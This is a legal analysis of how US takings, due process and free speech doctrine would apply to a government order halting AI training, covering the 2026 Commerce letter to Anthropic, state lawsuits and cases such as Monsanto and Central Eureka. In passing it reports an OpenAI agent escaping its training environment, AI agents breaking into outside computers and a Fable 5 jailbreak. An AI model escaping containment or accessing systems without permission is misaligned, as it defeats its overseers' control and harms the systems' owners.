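# Takings, due process and free speech challenges to a US government order halting AI training

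## What a halt order would do and which constitutional rights it could breach

A halt order is a binding government command to stop, or not to start, training AI models of a stated kind. A developer that received one could argue in a US court that the government had violated the Constitution by taking its property without paying, denying it a fair hearing or suppressing its speech. Its suppliers, customers and researchers might bring similar claims. As far as public reports show, no US court had ruled on such an order by early December 2026, so any prediction has to draw on older decisions about other industries and a few similar AI disputes from 2025 and 2026.

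### What the order would interrupt

Training is how a developer makes a model. Thousands of chips process a large body of data and repeatedly adjust a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights and the model's architecture together are the entire functioning model, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes, so someone who copies the weights has more or less copied the product.

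A training run is the whole computation that sets a model's weights, and it often lasts months. Developers usually save copies along the way, so it is hard to tell how much a developer would lose from an interruption. It may be able to resume from the last saved copy a year later, or it may find by then that the model is no longer worth finishing.

Many developers both own and rent chips. They rent them under compute contracts, which are agreements to pay for the use of chips or data centres, often whether or not the developer uses them. A halt order would stop the computing, but the developer would still owe the payments. Lawyers and economists use the term "stranded investment" for money already spent or committed that an order makes useless or less valuable.

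### Four kinds of order

A general order applies to everyone who trains a model using more than a stated amount of computation. Each large developer has to delay its next model, but none falls behind rivals under the same order. The owner of the chips, sometimes the developer but often a cloud provider that rents them out, may find them harder to sell or rent than expected, because every potential buyer or tenant faces the same limit. Customers keep the models they already use and wait longer for better ones. Researchers can still run small experiments but not large ones.

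A named-company order stops one identified developer from training. Its rivals continue, so it loses market position as well as time. The order harms others less, because customers can switch and a cloud provider can perhaps rent the idle chips to someone else. The developer will want to know why the government picked it and not its rivals.

Under a custody order, the government takes, holds or destroys chips or weights. This could harm parties that did not train the model, such as a cloud provider that rented its machines to the developer, or customers who lose a service because officials hold the weights it runs on.

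A publication ban forbids the release of weights, code or research methods but allows training to continue. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access may be barely affected, while one that offers its weights for download loses its only way to reach users. Researchers probably suffer most, since they can no longer publish their methods.

Only the general order and the named-company order are strictly halt orders. But a government might well add the other two to make a halt effective, seizing chips to prevent secret training or forbidding publication to keep developers abroad from continuing the work that US developers had stopped.

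### The three guarantees

The Fifth Amendment ends with the words "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". The government may therefore take property for public use, which lawyers call a taking, but it must pay the owner. The clause plainly applies when officials seize someone's chips for the government's own use. Courts have also applied it to some rules that leave owners in possession of their property but restrict its use very heavily. A developer challenging a general halt order would have to rely on those cases.

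The same amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". For a halt order, the important part is procedural due process, which entitles a company to notice of what the government is doing and a fair chance to respond, but not to a favorable outcome.

The First Amendment bars Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts apply the same rule to the rest of the federal government. A research paper is clearly speech, but it is much less clear whether model weights or the act of training count as speech. Even when something is speech, the government can sometimes restrict it for a good enough reason.

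These clauses bind the federal government. The Fourteenth Amendment applies the same limits to the states through its own due process clause, which the Supreme Court has long read to include the duty to pay for takings and the freedom of speech. A state legislature that ordered a halt would therefore face the same three challenges as a federal department.

### A worked example

The developer in this example and all its figures are invented. A general order bars training above a threshold for twelve months but lets the developer keep selling its existing models.

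| | Before the order | Under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $100 billion | $70 billion |
| Chips it owns | $10 billion | $7 billion, if they may only serve existing models |
| Unfinished training run | $2 billion spent | stopped |
| Compute contract | $5 billion a year for four years | still due, $5 billion of it during the halt |

The $30 billion fall in the company's value already includes the $3 billion fall in the value of the chips, the $2 billion for the stopped run and the $5 billion in rent, because an investor who values the company at $70 billion has allowed for all three. Adding the four figures, for a total of $40 billion, would count the same harm twice. The $30 billion may also reflect investors' fear that the government will extend the order beyond twelve months, which is a different kind of loss.

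The size of the loss depends on what it is measured against. The loss is 30% of the whole company's value, but it could be all or almost none of the unfinished run's value, depending on whether the developer can resume. The $2 billion is only 2% of what the company was worth.

The other kinds of order would change the figures. Under a named-company order, the chips might keep most of their $10 billion value because a rival could buy them for training, while the company's value might well fall below $70 billion. If the government seized the chips under a custody order, the full $10 billion would be at stake, not just $3 billion. A publication ban would let the training run finish.

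### The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026

The closest the federal government has come to such an order is a letter about access to two AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Their developer, Anthropic, received the letter on June 12, 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to a small group because of its hacking abilities, and had widely released Fable 5, a limited version, that same week.

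Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Bloomberg saw a copy and quoted it in a report published by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" wherever located. This covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Lutnick described how to apply and threatened civil and criminal penalties for disobedience, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

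Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter: the department tells one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security points out that such letters are an established tool and that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out on Mondaq:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the department may place temporary controls on emerging or foundational technology that national security depends on.
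- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, China and Russia included.

Anthropic could not screen out foreign nationals on short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The company believed the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said that it had only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could do the same. Officials may also have feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a single-sourced report mentioned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026).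 Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

Talks began at once, and the episode lasted eighteen days. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but kept the controls on Fable 5. The remaining requirements would stay in force "until further notice", and he reserved the right to adjust them, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day, in a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces.

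The letter's reported terms did not stop Anthropic from training. The company kept its chips and weights and could have started a larger training run immediately. The letter came closest to restricting development when it cut off foreign employees from the two models. Even Anthropic's warning that the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments" was about deployment. The letter resembled an order against a named company because it had a single target, and it is good evidence of how fast and with how little explanation the government may act. It is much weaker evidence of how a court would rule on a training ban. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk earlier in the year has the same limitation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes that designation,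 which cut off business with the company but not its training.

### Lack of authority and breach of a right

Most of the legal criticism of the June letter was about whether Congress had given the Commerce Department this power, not about constitutional rights.

The strongest doubt was about the word "export". Under the regulations, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on US soil can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of it. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question never sees the weights, and the Harvard Law Review essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release. The department might answer that a foreign laboratory can train a copy of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions (known as distillation). The essay replies that people can also reconstruct source code, with effort, from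 the finished version of a program, and the regulations do not treat handing over the finished version as this kind of export.

Mayer Brown adds that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. Rozenshtein (2026), however, judged in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear.

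If Congress had passed that bill on June 11, the dispute over remote access would be largely settled, but Anthropic would still have received an order on a Friday evening with no reasons and no chance to reply. That complaint concerns a constitutional right, which an ordinary statute cannot remove. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick on June 18 which statutes he relied on and whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in one of them. On due process, they asked whether Anthropic had seen the facts behind the department's concern and had an opportunity to fix the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told a House committee that the law required no interagency review, S&P Global reported.

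Statutory and constitutional claims sometimes overlap. Export regulations exempt software that is already in wide circulation, and sanctions law exempts "informational materials". Harvard Law Review's essay reads both exemptions as First Amendment values that lawmakers and regulators wrote into the rules, so a challenger may get from a statute what it would otherwise have to win from the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer that sued over the letter on June 23, argued partly along those lines. A claim for compensation, by contrast, generally presupposes that the order was valid. If a court finds that the official had no power to issue the order, it usually sets the order aside.

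From here on the assumption is that some law does authorise the halt.

### Two requests to stop development

Two pending lawsuits go further than the June letter, because the plaintiffs want a judge to restrict development itself. Both are in state courts.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened the earlier case on June 1, 2026, when his office filed its *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County. He accused the company of concealing ChatGPT's dangers. On September 28 he asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would hold while the case runs. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), most of his requests concern ChatGPT as a product. They would bar OpenAI from giving minors in Florida access, collecting data from children under 13 without written notice,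 making misleading claims about safety or human qualities, and using tricks to prolong conversations. But he also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing any AI models without independent third-party guardrails and approval. That would be a named-company order, but OpenAI could still develop models if it met those conditions.

Uthmeier relied on OpenAI's own warnings, writing, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models the Friday before, after an agent got out of its training environment through a security gap. A company that has already paused can blame an order only for the time after it would have resumed training, which complicates any later claim for money. OpenAI's spokesman said that it wanted policies for the entire industry and "not just one company", which matches the breadth of a general order rather than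 a named-company order.

It is also doubtful that an injunction could bind OpenAI's work outside Florida, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*. The consumer-protection statute behind the motion provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state". The motion was still pending on November 13, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states that sued OpenAI in October also want to limit development. They seek an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that these models are aligned with human values.

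The broadest request came on November 12, when four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court under a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. It cites that summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside computers, and the executives' statements about catastrophe. The allegedly unlawful practices include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves.

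The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta want an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's current best, according to Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026). The injunction would limit capability, whereas a general halt order would limit computation. Each company would have a different ceiling, and even a small, cheap training run would break the rule if it produced a more capable model. As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

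A private group's request for an injunction cannot breach the Constitution, but a judge's order granting it can, because the judge acts for the state. The Supreme Court has applied the First Amendment to such orders even where both sides are private. The law on takings is less settled. In *Stop the Beach Renourishment* (2010), a dispute over Florida beachfront, four justices thought a court decision could itself take property, and the other four who took part left the question open.

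## Which of an AI developer's assets count as private property

A court deciding a takings claim first asks whether the claimant had private property. The Constitution does not define the term, so courts look to other sources, mostly state law, for existing rules that treat the thing as property. Such rules are easy to find for a chip but hard to find for a plan to train a better model.

### Hardware and contracts

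Chips and data centres are clearly private property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a dispute over a federal demand for part of raisin growers' crops, the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes movable goods, just as it must for land. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the Court described property as a group of rights, including the rights to possess a thing, use it and dispose of it. So a developer that can keep its chips but is barred from training on them has lost part of its property in them. This doesn't settle whether the loss is large enough for the government to owe compensation.

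Rented chips belong to the cloud provider, and the developer has only a contract to use them. A valid contract can be property too, as the Court said in *Lynch v. United States* (1934), but that does not settle who bears the loss when an order makes the contract useless.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

The leading case on secret information is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). To sell a pesticide, a company had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit research on its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing such data. A 1978 amendment allowed the EPA to use the data to assess a competitor's application and to publish much of it. Monsanto argued that this took its property.

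The Court had never directly decided whether a trade secret could be property under the Fifth Amendment. It began with Missouri law, which protected trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. The owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and in bankruptcy it passes to the trustee. The Court had already accepted other intangible things as property, such as a lender's claim on a borrower's land. It held that the Fifth Amendment protected Monsanto's data to the extent that they were trade secrets under Missouri law.

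But the company won only part of its case, because the Court treated the data differently according to when Monsanto had submitted them:

- Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide law was silent about what the EPA could do with the data. Without an express promise, Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy.
- From then until September 30, 1978, the law promised to protect data that the company had marked as trade secrets. Breaking the promise would be a taking, unless the company received adequate compensation through the law's arbitration scheme.
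- After that, the law told applicants how the EPA could use and publish their data. Monsanto submitted data anyway and could not complain.

Monsanto's trade secrets were property in all three periods, with or without a promise of secrecy. The promise mattered at the next step, when the Court asked whether the EPA had upset an expectation that Monsanto had reasonably relied on.

Suppose a halt order lets a developer resume training once it has given its methods to federal inspectors. If the law promises to keep the methods secret, the developer has a good takings claim if an official later publishes them. If the law warns that officials may publish them, the claim is much weaker. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) therefore advises regulators not to promise secrecy, but notes that some scholars think the government may not make a company give up property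 in exchange for a licence.

Congress probably could not avoid a takings claim by declaring that existing weights are no longer property. The EPA similarly argued in Monsanto's case that federal law had displaced Missouri's property rules. The Court answered that if Congress could displace state property law in this way, the Takings Clause would have "lost all vitality".

### Weights, methods and patents

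Trade secret law is the main protection for model weights, largely because copyright and patent law suit them poorly. Musser explains that copyright requires a human author, whereas weights come out of a mathematical process. A patent requires an invention that the applicant can define precisely and that is more than an abstract idea. Weights are valuable because rivals do not have them, and most leading developers guard them closely, so they generally meet the requirements of trade secret law.

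A developer that offers its weights for download gives up their secrecy and so loses its trade secret property in them. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers still has a weaker right than a landowner, because trade secret law generally allows a competitor to work out a secret by studying a product it obtained honestly, and a competitor can learn a lot about a model from its answers.

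Weights from an unfinished training run are harder to classify. The trade secret definition the Court used in Monsanto covers information "used in one's business", and a half-trained model may not be in use. But the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and California's statute also cover information with only potential value. The last saved copy of the weights probably qualifies under those statutes, because a rival that stole it could finish the training itself.

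Training methods count as private property on the same grounds, as long as they stay unpublished. But some of what a developer regards as its methods is its researchers' skill, which they can take to their next employer.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Takings Clause protects patents. In *Horne* it repeated an 1882 statement that the government may not use a patented invention without paying, but the statement was not necessary to decide either case. In *Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018) it called a patent a "public franchise", a right that exists only because a statute grants it, but warned against reading the decision as a ruling on takings. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most claims for compensation from the federal government, held in 2006 that a patent owner has no constitutional claim when the government infringes the patent.

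A halt order might not raise the question of whether patents count as private property. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention but does not give the owner a right to use it. A developer barred from training therefore still has everything the patent gave it, except that the patent's term keeps running during the halt.

### A ban on training leaves the secret intact

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret. Once others may use the data, the owner has lost its property, even if the owner still finds the data useful. A training ban takes away much of the developer's use of its methods but doesn't reveal them to competitors. A publication ban doesn't reveal them either, and if anything keeps them safer.

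The developer has two replies. A 1961 appeals court decision, *Hartley Pen*, described the property in a trade secret as the power to use it "to the exclusion of the world", and a developer barred from using its method has lost part of that power even if the method stays secret. Secrets also lose value with time. If a foreign laboratory finds the same method during a twelve-month halt, the developer loses its advantage even though no official disclosed anything.

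These replies are probably not enough on their own. The Court also said that Monsanto could not have successfully challenged the government's power to regulate the marketing and use of pesticides, a burden that companies accept as part of doing business. A developer would have to show that the limit on use was severe enough to be a regulatory taking, not just say that the government had destroyed its secret.

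Forced disclosure destroys a secret. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to reveal their ingredients. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority had different reasons. One thought the law was a taking simply because disclosure wiped out the property completely. The other would have limited that rule to land, but found that the law failed the Penn Central test, which weighs economic impact, investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's act. A halt order could raise the same problem if it also required developers to publish details of their past training runs.

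### Training data and xAI's lawsuit

Other people own much of the text and images a developer trains on. Where the developer has paid for a licence, it has a contract right. It can more plausibly claim to own its knowledge of which data to use, in what mixture, and how to clean them.

Elon Musk's company xAI made that claim against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. It sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of the company's datasets and in its methods of cleaning them. It argues that even a combination of public sources can be a secret if the combination is new. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, objects in *Training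 Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming material it obtained from others as its proprietary information.

xAI's bolder theory was that the law is a per se taking, so that California must pay whatever its reasons. The argument starts from Monsanto's case: the core of a trade secret is the right to exclude others. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), which concerned union organisers' access to farms, the Supreme Court held that a regulation that appropriates an owner's right to exclude is a per se taking. AB 2013 forces xAI to publish its secrets, which ends its power to exclude anyone from them. Its second theory was that the law is at least a regulatory taking under the Penn Central test, because it destroys valuable information that xAI developed while the law still protected it.

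Both theories assume that a high-level summary would reveal a secret. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubted this before the court ruled. A company with a clever filtering method can say that it filters its data without explaining how. Hattingh also knew of no successful per se claim over trade secrets, though one of the two judges in *Philip Morris* accepted something close to one.

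On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that details of datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, according to Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, but found xAI's complaint too general and abstract to show that it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, as the law firm Jones Walker points out, which makes it harder for xAI to explain why it cannot. (The judge also found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on free speech or vagueness.)

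The company, now called SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. At the hearing on November 18 the judges appeared skeptical, Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. They had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

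State law can both create a property right in trade secrets and limit it. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), drug makers argued that an Oregon law on drug price reporting took their trade secrets, and lost. Judge Bea, who dissented on free speech, agreed with the majority on takings because Oregon's trade secret law had long contained an exception for the public interest.

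The drug makers have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. They ask, among other questions, whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can never reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay protected (SCOTUSblog, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*). A broad ruling could affect AI developers too, although their industry may not yet count as highly regulated.

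### Expected profits and the freedom to train

A developer's weakest property claim is to the opportunity it wants most, which is to train its next model and profit from it.

In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), a bank that sold a savings product for college fees accused a Florida state agency of making false claims about its own competing programme. The bank said this deprived it of property, including a general right to be secure in its business. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It said that the assets of a business, including its goodwill, are property, but that the activity of doing business or making a profit is not, because it gives nobody a right to exclude others. The case was about the Due Process Clause, but courts usually read "property" more broadly there than in the Takings Clause, so the reasoning should apply at least as strongly to a takings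 claim.

A developer might answer that its claim concerns its chips, not its business in general. The main obstacle to this argument is *American Pelagic Fishing v. United States* (2004). The company had fitted out a very large trawler to catch mackerel and herring in the Atlantic and had obtained federal permits. Congress then cancelled the permits and barred ships of that size from the fishery. The trial court found that the company had no property right in the permits but did have one in using the ship to fish, and awarded it about $37 million.

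The Federal Circuit reversed. It agreed that the permits were not property, since the government could revoke them and the company could not sell them. But it held that owning a ship did not include a right to fish in those waters, because Congress had taken control of the fishery in 1976, long before the company bought the ship.

An AI developer could distinguish its own case at that last step. The fish were a public resource under federal control, whereas a developer that runs calculations on its own chips in its own building uses nothing that belongs to the government. If no law required a licence to train when the developer bought the chips, training looks like an ordinary use of them. The argument would be much weaker for chips bought after Congress introduced a licensing system. A training licence that the government could revoke and the developer could not sell would probably not be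 property for a takings claim either.

### Sorting the example developer's assets

Below is a rough classification of the hypothetical developer's assets under a twelve-month general order. The example gives no separate value for the developer's trade secrets or patents.

| Asset | Amount in the example | Private property? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | $10 billion, falling to $7 billion | Yes |
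| Secret weights of its finished models | Part of the company's value | Yes, as trade secrets |
| Right to use rented chips | $5 billion a year | Yes, as a contract right, though the rent it owes is a debt |
| Unfinished training run | $2 billion spent | Doubtful: the saved weights may be a trade secret, but the money spent is not a separate asset |
| Choice and cleaning of data, unpublished methods | No separate value | Doubtful until the developer identifies particular secrets |
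| Patents, if any | No separate value | Doubtful |
| Freedom to train the next model | No separate value | No, except as a use of its own chips |
| Profits expected from future models | Up to about $20 billion of lost value | No |

The $20 billion is the $30 billion fall in the company's value minus $3 billion for the chips, $2 billion for the training run and $5 billion for a year's rent. The developer would therefore do better to base its claim on the chips and use the lost profits only as evidence of what the chips were worth to it.

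## Seizing or destroying chips and model weights compared with ordering them not to be used

The example developer can show that it owns its chips and its secret weights, but it must also show that the government took them. The easiest way is to prove a per se taking, because a court then skips the Penn Central balancing test. The government commits a per se taking when it takes physical control of property or leaves the owner with no economic use of it.

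### Physical control

In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, the Supreme Court considered a California rule that let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court asked whether the government had physically taken property for itself or someone else, or had only restricted what the owner could do with it. Six justices held that the rule was a per se taking, even though the growers kept their land and could still farm it. The other three thought the rule only regulated the growers' right to keep people out, and would have weighed its costs.

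The size and length of an appropriation affect only how much the government owes. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court found a taking where a New York law made a landlord accept a half-inch cable and two small boxes on her roof. It also found one in *Causby* (1946), where military aircraft flew low over a chicken farm on only 4% of take-offs and 7% of landings at a nearby airport. So holding a developer's chips for just a month is still a taking.

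Those cases were about land, but the Court applied the same rule to raisins in *Horne*, where growers had to hand over 47% of their crop in one of the years at issue. The Court accepted that a limit on raisin sales might have cost the growers just as much without being a taking.

The same is true of chips. In the worked example, a general order cuts the value of the developer's chips by $3 billion. If officials instead seized $3 billion worth of chips, the developer would lose the same amount but have a much stronger claim.

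### Loss of all economic use

The second route comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before a new state law barred him from building houses on them. A trial court found that the law had made the lots worthless. The Supreme Court held that a rule removing all economically beneficial use of land is a per se taking, unless property or nuisance law already barred the owner's intended use.

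Justice Scalia's majority opinion in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* said that owners of movable goods, unlike landowners, should expect that a new rule might make their property "economically worthless", because states have traditionally had extensive control over commerce. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, the government relied on this passage to defend its claim to part of farmers' raisin crops. The Court replied that the passage applied to restrictions on use, not to the government taking the goods themselves. *Horne* therefore helps a developer whose chips are seized, but it does little for one who keeps the chips and is ordered not to use them.

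A developer under a general halt order would probably fail the total-loss test anyway, because its chips can still serve existing models and are worth $7 billion. It could argue that the unfinished run is a separate piece of property with no use until training resumes. But a court might well consider all the developer's weights together, or its whole business. Lower courts also disagree about whether the total-loss rule covers trade secrets.

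### A coal mine and some gold mines

Two disputes from the Second World War show how much depends on physical control.

*United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) arose from the threat of a national coal strike. On May 1, 1943, President Roosevelt told the Secretary of the Interior to take over any mine where a strike had begun or was likely. The secretary seized most of the country's mines that day, including Pewee's. Mine officials had to agree to run the mines as agents of the government. Each mine had to fly the American flag and put up placards reading "United States Property!" The government also appealed to miners to dig coal for their country. The government kept control of Pewee's mine until October 12.

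Pewee sued for its operating losses. The justices in the lead opinion refused to treat the seizure as a pretence, because the government had announced that it was taking possession and had then gone into the mining business. All nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that there had been a taking, but they split five to four over whether Pewee should get any money for it.

The gold mines had closed seven months before that seizure. According to the opinion in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the country was short of copper and of the machinery and skilled miners needed to produce it. The War Production Board, which directed wartime industry, had already given gold mines the lowest priority for equipment. On October 8, 1942, it ordered them to close. Owners had seven days to stop breaking new ore and sixty to stop everything except maintenance. The order exempted small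 mines, and owners could appeal on grounds of hardship. From November, owners also needed permission to sell certain machinery. The board lifted the order on June 30, 1945, after almost 33 months.

Six mining companies sued in the Court of Claims, which at the time heard claims for money against the federal government. The court agreed that the order was arbitrary and that the companies deserved compensation. The government estimated that losing would cost it $30 million to $60 million. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling.

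Justice Burton, who wrote the majority opinion, had agreed that the coal seizure was a taking. But he said the government had not occupied or used the gold mines or taken possession of their equipment. It only wanted the owners to stop using up machinery and labour. The owners objected that they could no longer buy scarce equipment anyway, so the board's stated aim of saving materials made no sense and its real aim was to push their workers into copper mining. Burton answered that the board could pursue both aims, and that it had left miners free to choose their next job. Fewer of them chose copper mining than the board had hoped. Burton also said that many people lose their lives and freedom in war without compensation, and that a temporary business loss is small by comparison.

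Two Supreme Court justices dissented. Frankfurter took no position on whether the order was a taking, because he wanted the lower court to decide first whether a 1952 statute already entitled the owners to payment. Harlan thought the owners should win. According to him, this was the only order of the war that by its terms shut down a lawful and productive industry at severe cost. The owners could do nothing else with a gold mine, and the government got all it wanted from the mines, which was for them to close and release their workers. He saw no practical difference between the order and a seizure, and did not think payment should depend on "the ceremonial step of planting the American flag".

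### Is a training halt more like the gold mines?

A general order is much closer to the order that closed the gold mines. The developer keeps its buildings, chips and staff, and no official takes over its operations. A computation threshold exempts small developers, much as the board exempted small mines. The developer is also better off than the mine owners in one respect, because it can still earn money from its chips. An order that names a particular company may be unfair to that company, but it doesn't give the government possession of anything either.

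The developer's main reply would be that there is no war. In *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*, even a Court of Claims judge who voted against paying the owners wrote that no nation could justify such an order in normal times. That is a serious objection to how much sacrifice a government may demand, but it doesn't turn a ban on use into a seizure. In 2021 the majority in *Cedar Point* listed the gold mine order with zoning rules and a ban on selling eagle feathers as restrictions on use, for which courts normally weigh the costs.

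Harlan's argument would also apply to AI, since the government would get the idle chips it wanted. But any effective ban gives the government what it wanted, so his reasoning could require payment for many ordinary rules. His argument is more persuasive when the government uses the idle property. If the government stopped private training and then told the same data centres to train a model for the military, it would be using the chips itself, and the developer could compare itself to Pewee.

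### A twelve-month order and its renewals

The developer might argue that it has lost all use of the chips for training during the twelve months, even if they keep some value overall. Landowners tried a similar argument in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). In 1981 the agency had banned nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe while it worked on a plan. That ban and a second one lasted 32 months in total. The owners said that they had lost every use of their land for that time, so the *Lucas* rule applied.

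The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Stevens reasoned that ownership includes the future as well as the present, and that land recovers its value once a ban ends. If every total but temporary ban were a per se taking, the government might have to pay for routine delays in granting building permits. The planning newsletter CP&DR reported that delay is only one of the factors in deciding whether there was a taking.

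In a law review note on the case, Dumas approves of the Court's refusal to set a fixed time limit. One outside brief had suggested requiring payment after a year. Stevens declined to adopt that rule but said that bans of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". A twelve-month training halt would not exceed that period, so a developer is very unlikely to win on duration alone.

Chips, however, have a much shorter useful life than land. If a chip is useful for five years, a one-year halt uses up a fifth of that time, and the weights from an interrupted run may never regain their value. This weakens the comparison with Lake Tahoe, but the developer would still have to explain why a rule about land should apply to its chips, and why chips it still uses to serve customers have no economic use.

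If the government renewed the order four times, for five years in all, the developer would want the court to add the periods together. The dissenters in *Tahoe-Sierra* counted nearly six years, because a court order kept blocking construction after the agency's own bans expired. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that such a period "bears no resemblance to the short-term nature of traditional moratoria", according to CP&DR. The majority mentioned the theory that a series of "rolling moratoria" could amount to a permanent taking, but the Court had not agreed to decide that issue, so it remains open.

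The reasons for each renewal would probably matter a lot. The trial court had found that the Tahoe agency worked diligently and in good faith. A government could claim the same if it reviewed new safety evidence every year, but it would struggle to call the order temporary if it reissued it without any review.

### Custody, deletion, seals, inspectors and monitors

Orders that involve some physical control are harder to classify.

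If officials take every copy of the weights, the developer can no longer use or sell its model, and its position is much like that of the raisin growers. A promise to return the weights would not help the government much, because the growers won even though they had kept a right to part of any proceeds from their raisins. If officials take a copy and leave the original, the developer can keep serving customers, so it would have to rely on Monsanto's case and argue that it had lost its power to exclude others from a trade secret. That argument is strong if the government runs the model for its own purposes, but weaker if the copy stays locked away unused.

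The government might say that it is holding the weights to enforce the law. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), prosecutors kept a wholesaler's medicines as evidence against another company until they expired. The Federal Circuit denied the wholesaler compensation, although nobody had accused it of a crime, because the government had not taken the medicines for public use. Weights also go out of date, but this defence suits a criminal investigation better than a policy of holding the whole industry's models.

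The government may owe less for destroying weights than for keeping them. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Army had blown up oil terminals in Manila as Japanese forces approached. The Court denied payment because the Army had destroyed the terminals and had not "appropriated" them "for subsequent use" (reprinted in Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*). Officials who wiped a model minutes before hostile hackers could copy it would have a similar defence. Musser notes that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying, but it would be hard to claim an emergency after months of deliberation.

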